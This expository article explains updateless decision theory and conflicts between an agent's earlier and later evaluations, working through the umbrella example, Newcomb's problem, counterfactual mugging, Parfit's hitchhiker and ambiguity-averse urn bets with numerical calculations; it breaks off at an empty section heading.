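# Updateless decision theory and the conflict between an agent's earlier and later perspectives

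## One agent before and after it learns something

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should act on the plan that looked best before it made its observations, even if a different act looks better afterwards. The computer engineer Wei Dai first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. UDT is a response to cases where an agent forms a plan, learns something, and finds that the plan no longer looks best, although it wants the same things as before and has reasoned correctly throughout. Everyday decisions rarely produce this conflict.

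### A walk and a forecast

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Her utilities, which measure how much she prefers one outcome to another, are 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for walking dry with her hands free. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the same three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

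Now suppose she will hear a forecast before she goes out. Out of 100 such mornings, the forecast is for rain on 60, and it rains on 54 of those. On the other 40, the forecast is for dry weather, and it rains on 6.

The probabilities the walker assigns before hearing the forecast are her prior, and what she hears is her observation. The earlier self is the walker before the observation, and the later self is the same walker after it. When she hears the forecast she updates, replacing her prior with probabilities conditional on what she has heard. Philosophers also call this conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines it as the rule that an agent who becomes certain of something she had given a positive probability should set her new degrees of belief equal to her old ones conditional on it. A forecast of rain raises the walker's probability of rain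 to 54/60, or 0.9. A forecast of dry weather lowers it to 6/40, or 0.15.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two forecasts and two actions, the walker has four policies to choose from. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility calculated with the prior.

| Policy | On a forecast of rain | On a forecast of dry weather | Ex ante value |
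|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | 5 |
| Always leave it | leave | leave | 4 |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave | 6.4 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | 2.6 |

Following the forecast gives the highest total, 640 over the hundred mornings. She gets 5 on each of the 60 mornings when rain is forecast, 10 on each of the 34 that are dry as forecast, and nothing on the 6 when it rains despite a dry forecast.

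The later self can instead calculate each action's ex post value, which is its expected utility after updating. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker and leaving it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. After a forecast of dry weather, taking it is still worth 5, but leaving it is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Each forecast begins a different branch, meaning one way events can unfold, including what the agent observes. In both branches the later self, using only her new probabilities, picks the action that the best policy had assigned.

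This agreement is an instance of dynamic consistency, which means that the plan the agent judged best earlier is still the one she judges best when she has to act. She can still change her mind. She would have taken the umbrella if she had had to choose before the forecast, but she leaves it at home after a forecast of dry weather, as her plan already provided. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives a similar case, in which someone thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money, learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer, and drops the idea. Presumably the Tuesday self would have given the same answer if asked what to do on learning this. An agent is dynamically inconsistent only if she thinks "if X happens, I should do Y" and then, when X happens, doesn't do Y.

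Strong results support agents who maximize expected utility and conditionalize. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent will always seek free evidence that may bear on her decision. In the walker's case, the forecast raises the value of her best option from 5 to 6.4. In papers of the 1970s and 1980s, Peter Hammond argued that only a fully Bayesian agent, one who both maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes, can plan to follow whichever path through a sequence of decisions looks best at the start. It is therefore puzzling that such an agent could come to reject her own best plan. Her situation would have to differ from the walk in some important way, or her tastes would have to change.

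### Changed tastes and changed information

Economists have long studied disagreements between earlier and later selves that have nothing to do with learning. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. He assumed that this person knows exactly what each plan will bring, because risk and uncertainty would, he thought, only clutter the analysis. At time τ the person ranks plans by the quantity

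Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt,

where the integral runs over the whole period, C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far off the date is. Strotz was careful to separate this weight from any importance that the date has in itself. A man may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. A weight that depends on distance, however, changes as the day approaches.

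As the present date τ advances, the weighting curve moves forward with it. Unless the curve has a special shape, the weights of the remaining dates change relative to one another, and a person who reconsiders his plan will prefer a different one, even if everything he expected has happened. In Strotz's words, he is "a different person with a new discount function". The exception, which Strotz called the harmony case, is a weight of the form λ(t) = kᵗ, which discounts all future dates at one constant rate. Someone with that weighting who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957.

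People often seem to discount differently. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of their behavior, a reward in period i counts for 1/(1 + ki) of its full value, where k is a constant that measures impatience. The economics lecture slides *Time Preferences* give an example of the pattern such models are meant to capture. A person prefers 10 in the first period to 11 in the second, but prefers 11 in the third period to 10 in the second. The formula produces these preferences if k = 0.12 and utility equals the amount received. In the nearer pair, the 10 is valued at 8.93 and the 11 at 8.87. When both rewards come one period later, the values are 8.06 and 8.09. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver with similar preferences, who always plans to save for retirement but, each time the moment comes, would rather have one more small indulgence first.

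In an older case, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and still sail home. He foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast.

Changed information differs from changed preferences. Strotz's consumer may rank two complete consumption histories differently a year later, though he has learned nothing new about either. The walker would rank such histories the same way both times, because she likes free hands and dislikes getting wet just as much after the forecast as before it. Only her beliefs about the weather change. UDT concerns conflicts that remain when the agent's values are fixed in this way. Some of the remedies for changing preferences also apply to these conflicts, including Strotz's proposal that a person forecast his own later choices and plan around them, but the question of which self is right looks different.

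Strotz doubted that his version of that question had an answer. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and weighing one self's satisfaction against another's raises the familiar difficulty of comparing the welfare of different people. That difficulty disappears when only information has changed, because the two selves have the same ends. In most of life, the later self's judgment should then prevail, because she knows everything the earlier self knew and more. But the case for UDT depends on situations in which an agent who always defers to her later self can expect, according to her own prior, to do worse.

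### Why a predictor matters

Many of these situations contain a predictor (often called Omega in the literature), which forecasts what the agent would do and sets her payoffs accordingly. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever she chooses, and she values money in proportion to its amount. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what she should expect given that she does it. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so it is worth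 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act by what it would cause, and her choice can't change what is already in the box. If x is her probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and an agent who follows CDT takes both.

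On the walk, EDT and CDT recommend the same action, since carrying an umbrella is neither a cause nor a sign of rain. Unlike the weather, a predictor responds to the walker's plans, or at least to the traits that lead her to act on them. Her policy can therefore gain or lose her money before she has done anything, even if she never gets the chance to take the action it calls for.

Defenders of CDT accept much of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can say that before the prediction, a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will cause the predictor to fill the box. They add that taking one box is still irrational once the prediction has been made. So an agent whose tastes stay the same approves of a way of acting at one time and rejects it at another. The conflict also depends on how early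 the earlier time is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a case in which the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then favors taking both boxes from every standpoint after she is born, and would favor taking one box only from a standpoint before she existed.

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) learns nothing about the closed box before she chooses. She takes only that box, as she would have planned to. If the box is transparent, her later choice conflicts with her earlier plan. Once she sees the million, her choice no longer gives her evidence about whether it is there, so she takes the extra $1,000 as well. A good predictor will have foreseen this and will usually have left the box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023)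 gives this transparent version as an example where followers of both EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) would benefit from committing themselves in advance. Both also have reason to do so before counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for payment after the agent loses a coin toss.

Followers of CDT and EDT, as most philosophers understand those theories, are updateful: they choose the action with the highest ex post value. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest ex ante value and performs the action it assigns to what she has observed. Despite the name, an updateless walker still listens to the forecast and leaves her umbrella at home when it is for dry weather, because the best policy assigns that action to that forecast. She uses her prior probabilities only when she compares policies.

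Comparing whole policies would not be enough to make her updateless. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy-selection" because an agent who selects a policy while conditioning on her observation will not get the intended effect. Among the umbrella policies in the table, following the forecast and always leaving the umbrella both come to 8.5 once the walker has updated on a forecast of dry weather. The totals no longer include what each policy would have her do on a forecast of rain, so she is in effect comparing single actions again.

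Which calculation she uses makes no difference on the walk, but in front of the glass box it may determine whether she can get a million dollars. The ex ante calculation counts every branch, including those she now knows she is not in, while the ex post calculation uses all she knows about the branch she is in and ignores the rest. When the two favor different acts and her values have not changed, should she act on her earlier self's evaluation or her later self's?

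## When the earlier and later evaluations agree and when they part

The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation the agent might make. Each term is the probability of the observation multiplied by the value of the branch that follows it. For the walker who follows the forecast, the terms are 0.6 × 5 for a forecast of rain and 0.4 × 8.5 for a forecast of dry weather, which add up to 6.4. Each term depends on only one of her two decisions. What she does after a forecast of rain affects neither the probability of a dry forecast nor how well she fares after one. She can therefore find the best policy by maximizing each term separately, which is in effect what her later self does when she considers only the branch she is in.

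### Adding up the branches

To put this generally, let π be a policy, o an observation, and π(o) the action that the policy assigns to it. The ex ante value of π is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) · v(o, π),

where the sum runs over all the observations, P(o | π) is the prior probability that an agent with policy π will observe o, and v(o, π) is her expected utility in the branch where she does. Written this way, both factors can depend on the whole policy, including the actions it assigns in other branches.

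Suppose that they don't. Each observation is equally likely under every policy, and the value of each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. The sum is then separable:

V(π) = Σ P(o) · v(o, π(o)).

Here v(o, a) is the ex post value of action a after observing o. Let π* be the policy that takes the action with the highest ex post value after every observation, and let π be any other policy. In each branch, v(o, π*(o)) is at least as large as v(o, π(o)). Multiplying both sides by P(o) and summing over the branches preserves the inequality, so V(π*) is at least as large as V(π). The earlier self therefore can't improve on what her later selves would choose on their own. A best policy can include an inferior action only after an observation with probability zero, because replacing an inferior action with the best one after any other observation would raise V.

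In CDT, P(o | π) is the probability that the agent would observe o if she were to adopt π, while in EDT it is the probability that she observes o given that π is her policy. If she settles on her policy before anyone forecasts her behavior, the two probabilities are equal in the cases below. CDT and EDT then agree on the best plan, and the conflict is between that plan and the agent's later choice.

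An agent who compares whole policies loses nothing when the sum is separable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that she can always select the policy of responding to her observations as an updateful agent would, but an updateful agent can't always imitate the best policy. If their choices differ, the policy selector has the higher expected utility by the prior. This leaves open whether the later self has a reason to select policies too.

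### Free information and the case for updating

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, follows from the separable sum. An agent who has to act without looking must use one action for every observation, and the best she can expect is

max over a of Σ P(o) · v(o, a).

If she looks first and then takes the best action in whichever branch she finds herself, she can expect

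Σ P(o) · max over a of v(o, a).

Looking is worth at least as much as not looking, because choosing an action separately for each branch can't do worse than using the same one in all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize total income and is choosing between one tax regime for the whole country and a separate regime for each state. Giving each state the regime that suits it best does at least as well in every state as any national regime, and since everyone lives in exactly one state, it also does at least as well overall. It does no better if the same regime suits every state best, just as a forecast is worth nothing to a walker who would take her umbrella whatever she heard.

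The idea predates Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not itself change anything that matters to the decision. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless when it is needed. The agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she sees and then choose the best act. If she expected a worm in her brain to make her believe the opposite of what she saw, she would do well not to look. Finally, her acts must not affect how likely the relevant states of the world are. They often do in games against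 other agents, and in such games additional information can lower expected utility, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025).

The sum also assumes that the possible observations are mutually exclusive and that the agent can tell which one she has made. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in sixty directions, numbered from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53 she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for a similar bet on even. Before looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and wants neither. After a glance at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the bet on even seems to be worth 67 cents. She buys it and loses. She knows in advance that she will buy the losing bet wherever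 the hand points, so she should refuse to look. The example depends on her being unable to tell exactly what her evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow accept that this is open to dispute. The cases that motivate UDT don't require this inability, because the agent in them knows exactly what she has observed.

The branch-by-branch argument also supports updating itself. Before an observation, an agent can ask which rule she should use to revise her beliefs, given that she will act on the results. P. M. Brown answered this question in 1976, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) goes through the steps. After any observation, the act with the highest expected utility by the conditional probabilities is at least as good, by those probabilities, as the act another rule would lead her to choose. The earlier self's expected utility for a rule is the sum of these expected utilities,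 each weighted by the probability of the observation. So the earlier self always rates conditionalization as one of the best rules, and in some decisions as the only best one.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, gave a parallel argument in which the agent aims only for accurate beliefs. They proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good a set of beliefs is given how the world is. The proof needs a measure by which an agent always expects her current probabilities to score better than any alternative, a condition called strong propriety in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*. One such measure penalizes a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. By the walker's prior, her expected penalty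 is 0.105 if she updates on the forecast, and 0.24 if she keeps her probability of rain at 0.6 whatever she hears.

These arguments assume that the agent's beliefs don't influence the facts they are about. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, imagines that she is choosing a pet for her son and has an uncanny ability to match her choice to your beliefs. She buys a red salamander if you believe she has bought a red one, and a spotted salamander if you believe she has bought a spotted one. If you have no view, she tosses a coin. You then learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditionalization leaves you at 0.5 for red, with a penalty of 0.25 by the squared measure, although a plan to become certain that it is red would have made you exactly right. Horowitz thinks 0.5 still looks like the rational response. Because conditionalization does badly here as a plan, she takes the example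 as a reason to defend it as a good disposition to have. Her pet buyer is in effect a predictor who rewards beliefs, whereas the predictors in the following cases reward or punish actions.

### A payoff that depends on another branch

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, but her payoff in one branch depends on what she would do in the other. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* presented the problem. According to a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case, due to someone named Korff, in 2007. Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided Omega predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin has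 landed tails and asks for the money.

Nesov rules out several easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to build, and her payment changes nothing else in the world. He also stipulates that the coin fell the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, so she can't be paying to benefit a luckier counterpart.

If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying has an ex ante value of

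0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing has an ex ante value of zero. For the later self, who knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. Her values are the same as before the toss and she has made no mistake about the coin. The sum is not separable, because the value of the heads branch depends on the action that her policy assigns to tails.

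The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, or even very good. Suppose that it forecasts her response correctly with probability a, whichever response she would make, and that a refuser whom it mistakes for a payer also collects the $10,000. The two policies are then worth:

- paying: 0.5 × a × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000a − $50
- refusing: 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000a

Paying has the higher ex ante value when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 0.505. At 90% accuracy, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500.

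Subtracting one line from the other shows that switching from refusing to paying changes the ex ante value by $5,000 × (2a − 1) − $50. The $50 is the later self's loss of $100, weighted by the probability of tails. The first term is what the switch adds to the heads branch. The selves can disagree because the later self leaves this term out, knowing that she isn't in that branch. If a is 0.502, the branches are still linked, but the link is worth only $20, so both selves prefer to refuse. Separability is therefore sufficient for the selves to agree, but not necessary.

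The calculation also depends on what else the prior includes. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet one or the other, with prior probability p that it will be No-mega. With a perfect predictor, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so she should want to be a payer only if p is below about 0.33. Other commenters replied that No-mega is irrelevant once she has met Omega. But ignoring No-mega for that reason means updating on an observation, and if she may do that, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't also update on the coin. In Nesov's own version, the relevant prior already includes Omega's offer and leaves only the coin flip uncertain.

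A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob, who reasons well about how she plays. She wants him to think it is low. If she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she can't keep a high card secret. Suppose that high and low are equally likely and that Alice loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives to a high card. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at 0.5 and she loses 25 cents either way. Before she draws, she therefore prefers never to show her card, but once she is holding a low card, she can save 25 cents by showing it.

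Bob only has to know what sort of player Alice is, which he might learn from experience with people like her. The perfect foresight in Nesov's story makes the arithmetic simple, but the conflict can arise wherever other people respond to how someone would have acted in circumstances that never occurred.

### A branch that depends on the act within it

The agent's policy can also affect whether she gets to make the choice. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw there. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

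Suppose that she tells the driver she will pay. If her policy is to do so, she reaches the city with probability 0.99 and pays $1,000 there. With probability 0.01 the driver wrongly takes her for a liar and leaves her behind. The ex ante value of paying is therefore

−0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,990.

If her policy is to keep the money, she reaches the city only when the driver makes a mistake, and the ex ante value is

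−0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$990,000.

A policy of paying is better by $979,010 in expectation. It raises the agent's probability of reaching the city from 0.01 to 0.99, which is worth $980,000, and the expected payment is only $990. Nothing she does in the city affects how bad it would have been to die in the desert, so the value of each branch depends only on what happens in it. But once she has arrived, her probability of being in the city is 1 whether or not she pays, so she can keep $1,000 by walking away.

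Transparent Newcomb works the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which they credit to Drescher, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. We assume the forecast is right 99% of the time. The agent may see the second box full or empty, and in either case she can take it alone or take both boxes, so she has four policies.

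| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| take it alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take it alone | take it alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take it alone | $10,010 |

The best policy forgoes the $1,000 when the second box is full. A later self who sees the full box values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the second at $1,000,000. The earlier and later selves agree when the second box is empty, since both want the $1,000.

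Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay but that someone facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two decisions are equivalent, because in each an agent receives something worth $1,000,000 if the other party predicts that she will then give up $1,000. They suspect that people react differently because of the framing. The desert brings death to mind, the glass box draws attention to the visible money, and refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. If the hitchhiker cares about keeping promises, paying may also have the higher ex post value, in which case her earlier and later evaluations agree. They conflict only if she cares only about her survival and her money.

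In both of these cases the later self refuses to give up money that the earlier self would have given up. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case called counterfactual blackmail, in which the later self pays and the earlier self would have refused. A blackmailer releases a computer virus and demands payment to stop it, but attacks only people it expects to pay. Suppose the virus would do $150 of damage, the demand is for $100, and the blackmailer's forecasts are right 90% of the time. Someone who would pay faces an attack with probability 0.9 and an expected loss of $90, while someone who would refuse faces one with probability 0.1 and an expected loss of $15. Once the virus is running, however, paying saves the later self $50.

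### Why the later self refuses, and what it costs her to know

CDT and EDT recommend opposite choices in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but followers of either theory refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. By the time Omega asks for the money, each has updated and is certain that the coin landed tails. The follower of CDT considers what paying would cause, which is a loss of $100. The follower of EDT should expect, given tails, to have $100 less if she pays than if she doesn't. Paying would also be excellent evidence that she would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but since she knows it landed tails, this doesn't change how much money she should expect to have.

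The same reasoning applies when the agent is already safe in the city and when she can already see the million in the glass box.

Such an agent can therefore be worse off for knowing more. Suppose that Omega asks for the $100 while the coin is still covered, and will return it if the coin turns out to be heads. A follower of EDT who can't see the coin pays, because paying is evidence that she will get the $10,000 if the coin is heads. If Omega shows her the coin first, she refuses on tails. Omega foresees this and won't give her the $10,000 on heads, so the arrangement is worth nothing to her. With a perfect predictor, she should be willing to give up anything less than $4,950 to keep the coin covered until she has paid. A follower of CDT would pay while the coin is covered only if Omega had not yet made its prediction, because only then could paying affect the prediction.

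Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. The experimenter offers the agent a free look inside the closed box and tells her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and taking both would be evidence that the closed box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $799,000 more to her than taking both, so she should be willing to pay up to that much to avoid the look. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe her paying for a blindfold in transparent Newcomb.

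They also describe a case in which a follower of EDT pays and a follower of CDT doesn't. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumor is true. It then sends her a letter demanding $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumor is false and she will pay, or the rumor is true and she won't. Suppose the predictor is perfect and her prior probability of termites is 0.1. Since the letter has no effect on the termites, the expected cost is $100,900 under a policy of paying and $100,000 under a policy of refusing. But when the letter arrives, a follower of EDT reasons that if she pays there are no termites, and if she refuses there are, so she pays. A follower of CDT sees that paying can't change the state of the house and keeps the money, as her earlier self would have wanted.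 Whether an agent conflicts with her earlier self can therefore depend on which updateful theory she follows.

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for CDT as long as the experiment only gives the agent information about the state of the world and her observations are free. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, disagrees, and offers an example in which a follower of CDT should not even check the weather. She must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it forecast that she would look, and $2 in the white box if it forecast that she wouldn't. At first she thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 to her. If she does look, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes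 the black box, which by her initial probabilities is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Her choice changes because she learns that she looked, whatever the weather. Schwarz thinks the proof needs a further condition, that the probabilities of what she might learn don't depend causally on whether she chooses to look.

Ahmed and Salow think that the appeal of Good's theorem comes from a different principle, Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will make her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She can do this without learning the answer herself, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of a certain metal and another if it isn't. The principle is hard to deny because the wider set of options includes every option she had before, such as placing the same bet in either case. Looking before choosing can also make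 her action depend on the answer, but she can follow a policy this way only if she will still carry it out after she has looked. In front of the glass box, a follower of CDT or EDT can work out that leaving the $1,000 behind when the second box is full belongs to a policy worth $990,010, but the policy she will actually carry out is worth $11,000.

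## Disagreement that comes from attitudes to risk and ambiguity

The agents in the cases so far maximize expected utility. They disagree with their earlier selves because a predictor, or someone like Bob in the card game, responds to what they would do. An agent who values gambles by a different rule can disagree with its earlier self even when betting on draws from an ordinary urn.

### An urn with unknown proportions

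Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and Daniel Ellsberg introduced the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the agent doesn't know. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

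In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit. The agent has a set of admissible priors, and she values each bet at its lowest expected utility across those priors. In this urn the probability of red is 1/3, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remaining probability. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the value of a bet is its lowest admissible probability of winning.

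Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, discuss a two-step version. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black. In one variant a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays the prize whatever she would have bet.

| If the ball is yellow | Bet if it is not | Worst case beforehand | Worst case after "not yellow" |
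|---|---|---|---|
| she loses | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| she loses | black | 0 | 0 |
| she wins | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| she wins | black | 2/3 | 0 |

The last column comes from updating every admissible prior. If b is the prior probability of black, the probability of red after "not yellow" is (1/3)/(1/3 + b). This is 1 when b = 0 and falls to 1/3 when b = 2/3, so the updated probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The later self bets on red in both variants, although her earlier self had planned to bet on black in the variant where yellow wins.

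Nothing in the urn responds to her policy, and what she wins in each branch depends only on her bet there. With a single prior, the ex ante value would be a separable sum and the two selves would agree. Her rule, however, takes a minimum over the admissible priors p:

V(π) = min over p of Σ p(o) · v_p(o, π(o)),

where v_p is the expected utility in a branch according to p. She looks for the worst prior once, for the policy as a whole. When she plans to bet on black, a prior with few black balls does her no harm, because it has correspondingly more yellow ones. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, she has lost this hedge.

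Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how the reversal can cost her money in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). Suppose she is offered a free ticket on "red or yellow". For a fee of 0.1, she can instead have a ticket that wins on yellow and otherwise lets her choose between red and black. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she values the second ticket at 2/3 − 0.1, pays the fee, and then bets on red if the ball isn't yellow. Whatever the ball's color, she ends up 0.1 worse off than with the free ticket. If she does foresee her change of mind, she would give up any amount less than a third of the prize to avoid being told whether the ball is yellow. Good's theorem therefore fails for her too, even though the information is free and doesn't change the urn.

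### Known probabilities and the independence axiom

An agent who knows all the probabilities can reverse her plans in the same way. The numbers in the following case come from Wakker (1997), *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*. A fair coin determines her options. On heads she can choose a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or $40 for certain. On tails she can choose only between the last two.

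She uses a rank-dependent rule, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the gamble's outcomes. With the weights and utilities that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices, a 50% chance of the best prize has a weight of about 0.42. Taken alone, the certain $40 is worth 25.7 to her and the $100 gamble 24.2. But her best plan before the toss is to gamble on both sides, for $112 on heads and $100 on tails, which is worth 26.0. Taking the $40 on tails instead would lower the plan's value to 25.6.

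If the coin lands tails and she applies her rule to the options that remain, she takes the $40. On heads she would still take the $112 gamble, so the policy she carries out is the one worth 25.6. By her own initial valuation, even planning to take $40 whichever way the coin landed would have been better, at 25.7. The rule favors certainty, and after tails the $40 removes all her risk, but in a plan that includes a gamble on heads, it removes only some of it.

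These preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, she still does so when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. She prefers the $40 to the $100 gamble, but not when a coin toss mixes each of them with the $112 gamble. When the agent has to supply her own probabilities, Savage's sure-thing principle similarly requires that a result two acts share should not affect her choice between them. Ellsberg's bettor violates it, because adding a prize on yellow to both her options changes which one she prefers.

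The urn shows why such principles are tied to dynamic consistency. Suppose the later self ignores branches that can no longer occur. After learning "not yellow", she has the same information and remaining options in both variants, so she bets on the same color in both. For her plans to match her choices, she must also have planned to bet on the same color in both, whatever yellow paid, as the sure-thing principle requires here. Hammond's case for the fully Bayesian agent generalizes this reasoning.

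The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about which outcome she gets in each state of the world, not about the order in which she learns things. Hanany and Klibanoff explain that, under standard background conditions, an agent who departs from expected utility must give up at least one of three things: this assumption, dynamic consistency, or the habit of ignoring branches that can no longer be reached.

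### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up the third. He argued that an agent whose preferences are not separable has borne the risk of the branches that didn't happen, and that this can still affect what she wants now. Her later self should put each remaining option back into the original plan and value the whole plan. After tails, the gambler compares 26.0 with 25.6 and takes the $100 gamble, as she had planned.

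Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The coin favors Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

Most people would side with the mother, but Wakker objects that fairness, rather than her attitude to risk, explains her refusal. If she cares about fairness, giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just picking Abigail, and the mother has no reason to change her mind. The hitchhiker who cares about keeping promises is in a similar position. The gambler with the coin has no one to be fair to, so Machina has to maintain that the gamble she would have taken on heads directly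 affects what she should want after tails, which is harder to accept.

Following the plan does protect her from guaranteed losses. If she picks a plan that no other available plan beats in every state, and carries it out, she can't end up worse off in every state than she would have been under another available plan. This holds even if she doesn't maximize expected utility, but it covers only the options she foresaw. So a rule that violates independence leaves her open to the trick with the fee if she reapplies it after each piece of news, but not if she uses it once to choose a whole plan.

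### Letting the plan choose the beliefs

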